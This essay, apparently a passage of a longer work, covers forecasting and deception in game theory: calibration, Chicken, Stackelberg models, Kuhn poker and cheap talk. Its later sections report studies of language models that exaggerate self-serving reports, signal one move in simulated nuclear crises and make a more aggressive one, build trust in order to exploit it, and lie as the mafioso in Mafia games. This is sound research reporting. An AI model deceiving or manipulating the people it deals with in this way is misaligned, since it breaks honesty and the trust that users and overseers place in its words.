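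The players also need a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that gives consistent answers to questions about what programs will do, including the program that queries it. Its answers can make two options exactly equal in value, the coincidence that had zero probability for A and B. A computer can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but nobody can tell how close it has come at any time. The result shows that rational players can hold consistent beliefs about each other, but it doesn't give a practical way to forecast an opponent.

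### Forecasts that the opponent can read

Simple machines can also be impossible to forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red if it is fed the prediction that it will flash green, and green if it is fed the prediction that it will flash red. Nothing about the box is hidden or random, but a forecaster who has to feed it her own prediction will always be wrong. More data or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on the prediction she is about to make.

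She can easily predict the box if someone else feeds it a prediction, or if she keeps hers to herself. Ismael says that such interference hardly matters for forecasts of the tides but is very disruptive in social life, where published election forecasts affect who votes and investors trade on each other's predictions.

Giving probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the box flashes green if the forecast for green is below 50%, and red otherwise. It then always flashes a color that the forecaster gave at most a 50% chance, so her Brier score is at least 0.25. She does best by saying 50% every time, which earns her the same score as someone who knows nothing about the box, even though she knows exactly how it works.

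An opponent may not need to see a forecast to defeat it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered a person who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. If he knows what information the predictor has, and has time to reason from it as the predictor would, he can work out the prediction himself and do something else. The predictor's information therefore can't support a correct prediction of his choice. Scriven distinguishes this from a case where a prediction can be made but has to be kept secret.

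The argument depends on what the opponent knows. If the predictor has a source or skill the opponent isn't aware of, she can still predict him, so Scriven expects new insights to give an advantage for as long as they stay secret. An opponent who can't reconstruct the forecast can choose at random instead. This surprises the predictor half the time with two options and 90% of the time with ten.

Scriven adds that people can also falsify forecasts of how often they will do something. If the predictor says 30%, the person can do it 70% of the time. This method fails if the predictor says 50%, but the person could choose another rate, such as 80%. In matching pennies, he would then lose an average of 0.6 points per round once his opponent noticed. A player who cares only about winning therefore has no reason to falsify a published forecast of 50%, but he has a reason to falsify any other, because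 his opponent could use it to choose which side to show. Only a 50% forecast survives publication in this game, and it doesn't help either player choose.

### Calibration against an enemy

A forecaster can be better calibrated if the enemy has to move before seeing her forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can stay well calibrated in the long run, even if an enemy who knows her method chooses the events.

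One way to do this is to keep a record for each probability the forecaster uses. Suppose she predicts whether the box will flash green, and uses only multiples of 10%. There have been six more green flashes in total than she predicted after her forecasts of 40%, and three fewer after her forecasts of 50%. For her next forecast, she says 40% with a one-third chance and 50% with a two-thirds chance. A green flash will make the record worse if she says 40% and better if she says 50%, and a red flash will do the reverse. The expected harm and benefit nearly cancel, so the box can't do much damage to her records with either colour.

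She can always find two neighbouring numbers like this, or one whose record is already accurate, because a 0% forecast can't be too high and a 100% forecast can't be too low. In the long run, her errors shrink to about the gap between neighbouring numbers, which she can make as small as she likes. The method fails if the box's flash can depend on the number she has drawn.

This doesn't conflict with Foster and Young's theorem, because a forecaster can be calibrated without learning to predict, like the one who says 30% every morning in the rainy town. If an opponent is certain to show heads on half of all days and tails on the others, a forecast of 50% every day is calibrated but always off by 50 percentage points. Her method for the box doesn't require knowing how the box works, so a well-calibrated record against an opponent isn't evidence that she understands him.

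### Using a private forecast

A forecaster who keeps her prediction private avoids the trap of the red and green lights, but acting on it may reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a man's driving record and refuses to cover his car. The driver can tell from the refusal what the agent predicts, even though the agent hasn't announced it, and he may prove the prediction wrong by driving more carefully.

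Repeated games have the same problem. Suppose Even privately knows that Odd shows heads 70% of the time. Always showing heads earns Even 0.4 points per round, but an attentive Odd will soon notice the pattern, since a fair coin lands on the same side ten times in a row only about once in 500 tries. Odd will then switch to tails, and Even will lose one point per round.

Even could instead show heads 60% of the time. This earns only 0.08 points per round but is harder for Odd to detect. If Odd switches to tails, Even loses at most 0.2 points per round. How far Even should hold back depends on how long the game will last and how closely Odd is watching, and a forecast that Odd will show heads 70% of the time provides neither piece of information.

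## Can being the better forecaster make a player worse off?

In matching pennies, a perfect forecast that an opponent will play 50/50 is useless but harmless. When players share an interest in avoiding some outcome, such as a collision, the better forecaster can do worse. The political scientist Steven Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience in *Superior Beings* (1983), a book that uses game theory to analyze how an all-knowing God would fare against an ordinary person.

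### Chicken against someone who sees ahead

Brams's main example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers, here Iris and Max, race towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or drive straight. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Iris's ranking first:

| | Max swerves | Max drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Iris swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Iris drives straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

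Suppose Iris can foresee what Max will do, and Max knows this. If he swerves, she will drive straight, and he will get his second-worst outcome. If he drives straight, she must swerve or crash, so she will swerve, and he will get his best outcome. Max therefore drives straight. Iris predicts this correctly, makes her best response and gets her second-worst outcome.

Measuring how much Iris loses requires numerical payoffs rather than rankings, and the forum post *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* provides them. Both drivers get 0 if they swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −2 and the other gets 1. Without foresight, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight while the other swerves. In the third, both choose at random, driving straight one time in nine and averaging −0.22. Iris's foresight leaves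 only the equilibrium in which she swerves and gets −2.

For Iris's foresight to make her worse off, Max has to know about it and know that she would rather swerve than crash. He must also be able to settle his choice, because if he were going to lose his nerve at the last moment, Iris would foresee that and drive straight. Finally, Iris has to best-respond to what she foresees, and Max has to believe that she will. If he believed that she would drive straight regardless, he would swerve.

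Better foresight can hurt Iris even when it is imperfect. Suppose she acts on every prediction, and her predictions are right with probability p whatever Max does. Max then expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) from driving straight and p × (−2) from swerving, so he should drive straight if p is above 10/13, or about 77%. At 75% accuracy, Max swerves and Iris averages 0.75. At 80%, he drives straight and she averages −3.6, because she still crashes one time in five. She could limit her loss to 2 by ignoring her predictions and always swerving.

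*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a similar game, which Soares and Fallenstein described in 2015. A person and a program that can simulate the person each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The person writes 9, reasoning that the program will foresee this and write 1. This works even if the person knows almost nothing about the program except that it predicts well. One commenter noted that the same thing would happen if a player showed their number and left the room before the other had chosen.

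The paradox is uncommon among simple games. There are 78 different games in which two players have two moves each and strictly rank the four outcomes. Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, finds that only Chicken and five others are vulnerable, meaning that if the opponent knows about the forecaster's foresight, the opponent is guaranteed their best outcome and the forecaster gets a worse one. He excludes games where this would happen anyway because a player has a move that is best whatever the other does. His count doesn't measure how often real conflicts resemble Chicken.

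### The power to bind oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that settling one's choice first can help, because control over an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he would refuse it. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, she has to accept that price.

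This is a commitment, meaning that the buyer has bound himself to a move in a way the seller can see and believe. It can fail if the seller offers the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, or if she doesn't hear about the bet in time. If buyer and seller both commit by letter and the letters cross in the post, they may be bound to incompatible prices, in which case there will be no sale.

*Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams, 2001) mentions that a driver in Chicken can commit by ripping off the steering wheel in full view of the other driver. Max doesn't need to do this for Iris, because she will foresee his choice anyway. But when Iris wants to commit, she has to make Max notice her commitment and believe it. Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can benefit from being out of reach, provided the other side knows it, because nobody can deter him by announcing a commitment.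 Iris can't benefit in this way, because she foresees every commitment Max makes.

### The follower's position

Economists study commitment with the leader-follower, or Stackelberg, model. The leader commits to a move, and the follower sees it and makes her best response. The leader can predict her response to each of his possible moves, so he can choose the move that leads to the best result for him. A forecaster who always makes her best response to the move she foresees is in the follower's position, even if both players act at the same time.

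An exercise from MobLab, a maker of classroom economics games, shows what this can cost. Two firms sell the same product and choose how much to produce. The figures fit a market where the price in dollars is 150 minus the firms' total output in thousands of units, and each unit costs $30 to make. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 40,000 units, the price is $70, and each earns $1.6 million.

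Now suppose the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own. The first firm produces 60,000 units. The second firm would earn $800,000 if it still produced 40,000, but it earns the most, $900,000, by cutting its output to 30,000. The price is then $60, and the first firm earns $1.8 million.

The extra information therefore costs the second firm $700,000. Its expectations are correct in both versions, since it also expects 40,000 units when the firms choose at the same time. It earns less because the first firm can now influence its output. If the second firm couldn't see its rival's output and kept producing 40,000 units, the first firm would earn only $1.2 million by producing 60,000, so it would have no reason to produce that much.

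The follower isn't always worse off. Suppose instead that two firms with negligible costs sell competing products and choose prices. Each sells 40,000 units when their prices are equal, and 1,000 more for every dollar by which it undercuts the other. If they choose at the same time, each charges $40 and earns $1.6 million. If the second firm sees the first firm's price before choosing its own, the first charges $60 and the second charges $50. The second firm then earns more than the first:

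| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms choose output at the same time** | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| **Second firm sees first firm's output** | $1.8 million | $0.9 million |
| **Firms choose prices at the same time** | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| **Second firm sees first firm's price** | $1.8 million | $2.5 million |

The first firm has to produce more to make the second produce less, and the extra output lowers the price for both. It has to raise its own price to make the second charge more, which sends customers to the second firm. The first firm gains from influencing the second in either case, but the second benefits only when the first raises its price.

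*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* considers two-player games in which the leader can also commit to a mixed strategy. It proves that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as when both players choose at once. The follower has no such guarantee, as the two kinds of market show. Most of the paper's conclusions also fail with three or more players, so a leader who faces several rivals can't count on an advantage either.

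Foresight is most clearly an advantage when one player's gain is the other's loss. Schelling notes that moving first never helps in such games if the players are rational and fully informed. In matching pennies, a player who can foresee the opponent's coin wins every round, whichever side the opponent commits to. Max, however, can use Iris's foresight against her because they both want to avoid a crash.

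### Ways out for the forecaster

Iris could hide her ability. If Max doesn't know about it, he has no special reason to drive straight, and her foresight can only help her. She drives straight when he is going to swerve, and swerves when he isn't. But if she plays often, her ability will be hard to keep secret, because other drivers will notice that she never crashes and swerves only when she needs to.

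She could also refuse to look. This returns her to ordinary Chicken, where she might do better than −2 but might also crash. She would have trouble convincing Max, because once he has made his choice, she would always do better by looking. A promise not to look is therefore unlikely to convince him, but a blindfold that he can check might work. Schelling argues more generally that ignorance can be an advantage only if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account.

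The forecaster can also commit first. If Iris rips off her steering wheel before Max has settled his choice, and he sees her do it, he will swerve. A commenter on the number game similarly suggested that the program could change itself to always write 9. A forecaster who commits can no longer act on her forecasts, and committing helps only if the opponent finds out in time. According to the forum post on Chicken, if both players commit, both lose.

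An action forecast would help Iris here. If she knew what Max would do after each commitment she could make, she would know whether ripping off the wheel would make him swerve or come too late. Her ability in Brams's example is narrower, since she foresees only the move Max is going to make. (Whole plans can include commitments too, which gives a plan forecaster still more to compare.)

Foresight can benefit both players if the forecaster makes the right commitment. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), Iris commits to cooperating only when she predicts that Max will cooperate, and her predictions are right with probability p. Max expects 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so he should cooperate if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. If Iris instead chose her best response to each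 prediction, she would always defect, and so would Max. Brams calculates similar thresholds for players who can each predict the other, and thinks it reasonable to assume that the Cold War superpowers could do this because they had spy satellites.

Brams's own solution to the paradox is to let the players keep moving. In his theory of moves, they start from some outcome and take turns choosing whether to switch or stay, and the game ends when the player whose turn it is stays. Each player looks ahead to where the moves will end, and only the final outcome counts. Brams and Ismail (2021) set out the full rules in *Every Normal-Form Game Has a Pareto-Optimal Nonmyopic Equilibrium*.

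Suppose both drivers are swerving, which gives each a 3. If Iris switched to driving straight, Max could do the same. Iris would then have to swerve again to avoid a crash, leaving her with a 2 and Max with a 4. She foresees this and doesn't switch. Max reasons the same way, so both keep swerving.

If they start instead from the paradox's outcome, with Iris swerving and Max driving straight, Iris can threaten to drive straight too. Max would then have to swerve, leaving him with a 2. He does better by swerving before she acts, because Iris will then stay put and both will get a 3, so her foresight no longer leaves her with a 2.

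This assumes that passing through the outcome in which both drive straight does the players no harm as long as they don't stay there. But drivers can't undo a collision, and firms that end a price war don't get back the money they lost in it. The theory fits a standoff better, where each side can take a threatening position and withdraw before anything irreversible happens.

In *Game theory and omniscience*, Jordan (2023) rejects Brams's solution for "normal games" and concludes that omniscience helps a player in some games and hurts in others. Jordan is right about Chicken when each driver makes a single, final choice, because the theory of moves replaces that game with a different one. Brams's argument works when the players can reconsider, but even then, further moves may not resolve a second paradox of omniscience, which Brams himself identifies in six games.

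### Leaders who face calibrated forecasters

Real followers rarely foresee a leader's exact choice and are more likely to estimate it from experience. Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, asked how well a leader can do against a follower whose forecasts are merely calibrated. In each round, the leader picks a pure or mixed strategy. The follower forecasts it without seeing it and plays her best response to the forecast. Afterwards she observes the strategy, or at least the move it produced, and the leader observes her response.

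Let V* be the most the leader could get in a single round if he knew the follower's payoffs and she could see his strategy. Provably, no method gives the leader a long-run average payoff above V*, and some method gives him V* even though he starts without knowing the follower's payoffs. Having less information than in the standard model doesn't protect the follower, because her calibrated forecasts are enough for the leader to get V*.

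The leader can't average more than V*. In the rounds where the follower made one particular response, calibration requires her average forecast to match the leader's average strategy. Her response was best against each forecast, so it is also best against their average. The leader's average payoff in these rounds is therefore no better than if he had openly committed to his average strategy and she had responded to it, which by definition is worth at most V*. The same is true for each of her other responses.

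In the output example, if the second firm expected its rival to produce 60,000 units, it would produce 30,000. The first firm could then secretly produce 45,000 and earn about $2.03 million instead of $1.8 million. But if it did this repeatedly, the second firm's forecasts of 60,000 would be consistently too high, so they would no longer be calibrated. Calibration therefore protects a follower against this kind of deception, but not against a leader that really does produce 60,000 units every time.

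Other learning methods can leave the follower more open to exploitation. Haghtalab and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if the follower only keeps her external regret low, the leader can sometimes get much more than V* by creating patterns in his past moves that lead her to respond badly.

To reach V*, the leader first experiments. He repeats a strategy until the follower's forecasts catch up, notes her response and tries another. He then settles on a strategy that is close to the best but leaves some margin, so that small errors in her forecasts don't change her response. This works only if the response he wants is her best one against a range of similar strategies. Her forecasts must also be calibrated over every long stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game, or they might not catch up with his latest strategy.

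This method guarantees only that the leader's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/14), where T is the number of rounds, so he may need more than 16,000 times as many rounds to halve it. Haghtalab and colleagues show that he can reduce it faster if the follower's forecasts adapt quickly to changes in the leader's behaviour, which makes a follower who learns faster easier to lead.

Another assumption of the model is that the follower cares only about the current round. Suppose Iris plays 100 rounds of Chicken against a leader who always drives straight. Once her forecasts reflect this, she swerves every time and loses about 200 points in total. If she refused to swerve, and five crashes made the leader swerve from then on, she would lose 50 points in the crashes and gain 95 in the remaining rounds. Her forecasts could be perfectly calibrated in either case.

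## What does deception require beyond forecasting?

Forecasting an opponent means estimating what he will do, whereas deceiving him means managing what he expects you to do. His expectations depend on what he can see, how he interprets it and what he remembers about you. A firm that really does produce 60,000 units every time influences its rival by making the rival's forecast come true, but a deceiver wants the forecast to be wrong, or at least too vague to use. Forecasting helps with deception, since a general who knows that the enemy's scouts count campfires knows what to fake, but he also has to get fires lit in the wrong place and keep the real camp dark.

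### Bluffing in a three-card game

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to three cards so that he could solve it completely. Two players, here called Flora and Sam, each put one chip in the pot and draw one of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Flora acts first and can either bet another chip or pass.

- If she bets, Sam can call by adding a chip too, and the higher card then wins two chips from the other player. He can also fold, which costs him the chip he has already put in.
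- If she passes, Sam can pass too, and the higher card wins one chip. He can also bet, and then Flora has to call or fold.

Some of the choices are easy. Nobody should fold a 3 or call with a 1. Betting with a 2 is pointless, because a 1 will fold and a 3 will call. The players still have to decide how often to bet with a 1 and how often to call with a 2. Betting with a 1 is a bluff, because it can win only if the other player folds, and calling with a 2 beats only a bluff. Flora must also decide whether to bet her 3s at once or wait.

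Sam has only one equilibrium strategy. He always bets or calls with a 3, bluffs one-third of the time with a 1 after Flora passes, and calls one-third of her bets when he has a 2. Flora has a range of equilibrium strategies. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on a poker program that learns to exploit weak play, uses one of them as its benchmark. In that strategy, she always bets with a 3 and bluffs one-third of the time with a 1. With a 2 she passes, and if Sam then bets, she calls two-thirds of the time.

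These frequencies leave the other player with nothing to exploit. Suppose Flora has passed with a 2 and Sam bets. He bets with all his 3s and a third of his 1s, so a quarter of these bets are bluffs. Flora loses one chip if she folds. If she calls, she averages ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−2) = −1, the same loss. If Sam bluffs more often, she should always call, and if he bluffs less often, she should always fold.

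The table gives Flora's average result in chips for each of the six equally likely deals:

| Flora's card | Sam's card | Both play the equilibrium | Sam never bluffs and Flora knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| 1 | 3 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | −5/3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | +4/3 | +4/3 |
| **Average** | | **−1/18** | **+1/18** |

In equilibrium, Flora loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, probably because she has to act first, as Kuhn suggests.

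If Sam stops bluffing, his average result doesn't change at first. As long as Flora keeps calling two-thirds of the time, he loses one chip on average with a 1 whether he bluffs or gives up. But once she notices, she can fold every 2 when he bets. He then loses 50 chips in 900 hands instead of winning 50. He can't fix this by changing how often he calls with his 2s.

The whole difference comes from the deal in which Sam has a 3 and Flora has a 2. When Sam sometimes bluffs, Flora often pays to see his card, and his 3 wins an average of 5/3 chips, compared with one chip when he never bluffs. The bluffs themselves earn nothing extra, but they make Flora more likely to pay when Sam has a strong hand.

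Sam couldn't learn this from a forecast about the present hand. If he has a 1, his expected loss is one chip whether he bluffs or passes. To see why he should bluff, he needs a plan forecast that includes how Flora will respond once she has learned his habits.

Flora doesn't need to bluff if she hides her strong hands. In another of the equilibria Kuhn found, she passes with every card, even a 3, and still loses only 1/18. But if she bets all her 3s and never bluffs, Sam will learn to fold his 2s, and her losses will double to 1/9. Her bets must not reveal her card, and bluffing is one way to ensure that. Kuhn also found that when a bet is twice the size of the initial stake, Flora never bluffs, Sam bets only with a 3, and the game is even.

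### Making the truth believable

Sometimes a player wants the opponent to have an accurate forecast but can't make him believe it. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of this problem. It concerns cheap talk, meaning messages that the listener can't check and that don't in themselves reduce the sender's payoff. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turned the model into a test for AI systems.

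Suppose a car needs between $0 and $1,000 of repairs, with every amount equally likely. Only the mechanic knows the amount. The customer wants to spend exactly what the car needs, while the mechanic wants him to spend $120 more. Each person's loss is the squared difference between the amount spent and the amount that person wants.

If the customer believed exact figures, the mechanic would add $120 to each one. The customer would expect this and subtract $120, so the mechanic would add more, and so on. But the customer can believe a rougher statement. Suppose the mechanic says only whether the car needs "a little" work, meaning less than $260, or "a lot". The customer then spends the average for that range, which is $130 or $630. If the car needs $200 of work, the mechanic would like the customer to spend $320. That is closer to $130 than to $630, so he truthfully says "a little". If the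 car needs exactly $260 of work, he would like the customer to spend $380, which is halfway between $130 and $630, so the cutoff has to be $260.

The closer the mechanic's interests are to the customer's, the more precise he can be. If he wants the customer to overspend by $80, he can credibly distinguish three ranges. At $40 he can distinguish four, and at $10 he can distinguish seven. If he wants the customer to overspend by $250 or more, the customer can't learn anything from what he says.

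The mechanic in this example has a perfect forecast of what the car needs, but in the two-range case the customer still spends an average of $154 too much or too little. The mechanic's average loss is more than three times what it would be if the customer knew the right amount. Knowing more about the car wouldn't help the mechanic, because the customer doubts his motives.

One remedy for deception is a signal that costs a liar more than an honest person. Suppose 5% of a good dealer's cars and 40% of a bad dealer's cars need a $1,000 repair in the first year. A one-year warranty costs the good dealer an average of $50 per car and the bad dealer $400. If buyers will pay $200 more for a car with a warranty, only the good dealer gains by offering one, so buyers can take the warranty as evidence of quality. But even if his 5% forecast is accurate, the good dealer needs enough money to honour the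 warranties.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the mechanic's role to eight language models, using a number between 0 and 1 instead of a repair bill, and collected 39,569 messages. Without hints about the equilibrium, the models mostly reported the true number plus the amount by which the listener had to overshoot to give them their highest payoff. When that amount was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of this sum. The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because the listener was a statistical program that had learned how their messages related to the truth and could undo the exaggeration. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

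When told how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models gave the correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the conflict of interest. The other four almost never did. But the hint usually lowered the models' payoffs, because this listener could already correct for exaggeration. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would be vague if vagueness raised their payoffs. It also doesn't show that their exaggeration is harmless, since a listener who took the numbers at face value would have chosen the action with the highest payoff for the model.

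### Can anyone deceive a perfect forecaster?

If Flora could foresee Sam's card, he couldn't bluff her. Against his equilibrium strategy, she would win a third of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. Some of this gain would come from bluffing. Whenever she had a 1 and knew that Sam had a 2, she would bet, because he folds two-thirds of the time. If Sam noticed that she never bluffed into a 3, he might start calling with his 2s, and she would lose two chips on each bluff. Like Even with a private forecast in matching pennies, she would have to hold back to keep her advantage.

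A forecaster might instead be perfect in the weaker sense that her probabilities are right given what she can observe. When Sam bets after she has passed with a 2, this version of Flora correctly puts the chance of a bluff at 25%. She doesn't believe anything false, but she still calls many of the bets he makes with a 3, because he has kept his card secret.

Calibration alone offers even less protection. Suppose an ally keeps 99 promises about minor matters and breaks the one that decides a war. A forecaster who gave each promise a 99% chance of being kept would be perfectly calibrated, with an excellent average Brier score of 0.0099. The ally could still choose to break its word when trusting it would harm her most.

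A forecaster who is right about every event can still fall for a bluff about something that never happens. Suppose a farmer without a bull puts up a sign warning of one, and walkers stay out of his field. The forecaster correctly predicts that no bull will injure anyone there this year, but she would predict the same for a field with a dangerous bull that everyone avoids. To decide whether to cross the field, a walker needs an action forecast, which predicts what would happen if he crossed.

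Threats between governments can work the same way. If one government falsely threatens to retaliate against an attack, and its enemy believes it, there will be no attack and no retaliation. An event forecaster can correctly predict that neither will happen while the bluff succeeds. To call the bluff, the enemy needs to know what would happen if it did attack.

An action forecaster could supply this, but a government that can see through a bluff may still be unable to carry one out. To mislead an enemy about where an attack will come, it needs decoys or false documents that the enemy will find. To keep the real plan secret, it needs people who won't talk and preparations that look ordinary. To make the enemy believe a true warning, it may have to do something expensive, like the dealer who offers a warranty. A forecast can help the government choose among these measures, but it still needs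 to have them available.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an actual move, which didn't have to match. Because each model had to record its forecast, signal and move, the simulation separates forecasting from deception unusually clearly.

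The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a score that the models couldn't see, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the side that escalated further generally gained territory. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games in all:

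| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average forecast error, in points** | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| **Moves that matched the signal (within 50 points)** | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| **Moves more aggressive than the signal** | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| **Wins against other models** | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The better forecasters won more often, but with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The pattern also depended on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its own, but with a deadline, Claude won only two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. The forecast errors aren't fully comparable either. About 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts came from a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went above 125 points, which probably made its opponent easier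 to predict.

Gemini departed from its signals most often but won least, so more frequent deception didn't bring more wins. Payne argues that Claude deceived more skilfully, by building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. When Claude's move scored below 200 points, it matched the signal 84% of the time. When it scored between 200 and 500, it was more aggressive than the signal 70% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates the pattern, because it groups turns by the move Claude made. Even if a model's moves differed from its signals at random, its most aggressive moves would tend to be those that exceeded its signals.

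The models in the study saw each other's signals only on the following turn. A false signal therefore couldn't mislead an opponent about the move it described, though it could affect the sender's reputation. The study shows how often models announced one thing and did another, but not how often this deceived an opponent.

In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat and then made only a conventional attack. On the next turn, Gemini predicted all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes worth 725 points. One of the simulation's random accidents then turned this into all-out nuclear war. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for not following through. But GPT-5.2 had also signalled 725 that turn, so it had announced the move honestly. Its earlier behaviour misled Gemini, and Payne acknowledges that GPT-5.2 may not have intended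 this.

The models also had opportunities to reveal a useful truth. Accidents made moves more aggressive than intended in 18 of the 21 games, and only the model whose move had changed knew it was an accident. No model ever told its opponent. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which can lead to escalation that neither side wants. But an explanation might not have helped, because a model that had escalated on purpose could have given the same one.

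The instructions may have encouraged deception. They described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable, and several scenarios included a warning that backing down would be disastrous. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how much any model would deceive without such instructions. Payne also cautions that 21 games are too few to be confident in all the findings.

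### Liars and detectives

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, ran 14,000 games of a simplified version of the party game Mafia. One player, the mafioso, kills a villager during the night, and another, the detective, learns who the mafioso is. These two and the remaining villager then talk for two rounds and vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, so the villager has to decide which of them is lying.

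The detective knows for certain who the mafioso is and only has to convince the villager, yet detectives still lost 35% of the games. Some made little effort to persuade, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which did not reveal its role in 70% of its games as detective. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective and almost always revealed its role in the first round, but this did not always work. In one game it correctly named the mafioso, and the villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4, replied that it was leaning towards believing the accusation but then voted to arrest the detective.

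Details that had no bearing on accuracy, such as speaking order, affected who was believed. Detectives won 65% of the time overall but 72% when they spoke last, and mafiosi won 35% overall but 41% when they spoke last. A detective who wants to be believed therefore has to think about timing as well as the facts.

Costa and Vicente describe each model with three numbers: m for how well it deceives as the mafioso, d for how well it reveals the truth as the detective, and v for how well it tells the two apart as the villager. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, their formula is:

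log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

If the mafioso and the detective are equally persuasive, or the villager can't tell them apart, the formula gives the mafioso a 50% chance. On combinations of models that Costa and Vicente hadn't used to estimate its numbers, the formula's squared error was 77% lower than that of always predicting 50%. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, but the result suggests that the formula at least partly reflects the models' abilities.

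Other studies also suggest that lying well and spotting lies are different skills. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) found that language models playing the mafia were harder to detect than human players. *WOLF* (2025) describes several earlier experiments in which models lied convincingly but were poor at noticing when others lied. Players expect lies in these games, and Costa and Vicente's prompt mentions deception as a way to win. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often models would lie to people who trusted them.

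Costa and Vicente didn't ask for probability forecasts, so their results can't show directly whether better forecasters are better liars. But one model, Claude Sonnet 4, took part in both their experiment and Payne's. It had the smallest forecast errors in the nuclear crises, yet it was the worst of ten models at identifying the mafioso. It voted correctly only 51% of the time, about the same as chance, while the much cheaper Grok 3 Mini was right 86% of the time. Differences between the two experiments' prompts could account for some of the contrast, but Claude's skill at predicting an opponent's next move didn't carry over to judging which of two players was telling the truth.

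## What is the difference between predicting an outcome and steering it?

The farmer's warning sign changed where people walked, and an honest forecast can change behaviour too. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will collapse, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause the collapse. The sociologist Robert Merton called such a forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast can also be self-defeating, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and avoid it, so the road stays clear. A forecaster whose audience reacts has some control over the event, and she may not be able to decide what to announce just by aiming to be accurate.

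### Correct forecasts in spite of reactions

In 1928, Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people's reactions could falsify them. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, who studied election polls, proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. It exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and responds continuously to the forecast, which means a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

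Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay home if they think she is safe, so she loses a quarter of a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, she gets 57.5%, but if the pollster publishes 58%, she loses two points and gets exactly 58%.

Such a number must exist if the candidate's result never jumps as the forecast gradually changes. If the pollster raised the forecast from 0% to 100%, her result would start at or above the forecast and end at or below it, because she can't get less than 0% or more than 100%. The two must therefore be equal somewhere on the way. Both 1954 papers used a more general theorem by Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several numbers at once.

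Finding the number is harder. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe her. If half as many supporters stayed at home, the correct forecast would be 58.9%, not 58%. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in well-behaved economies, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

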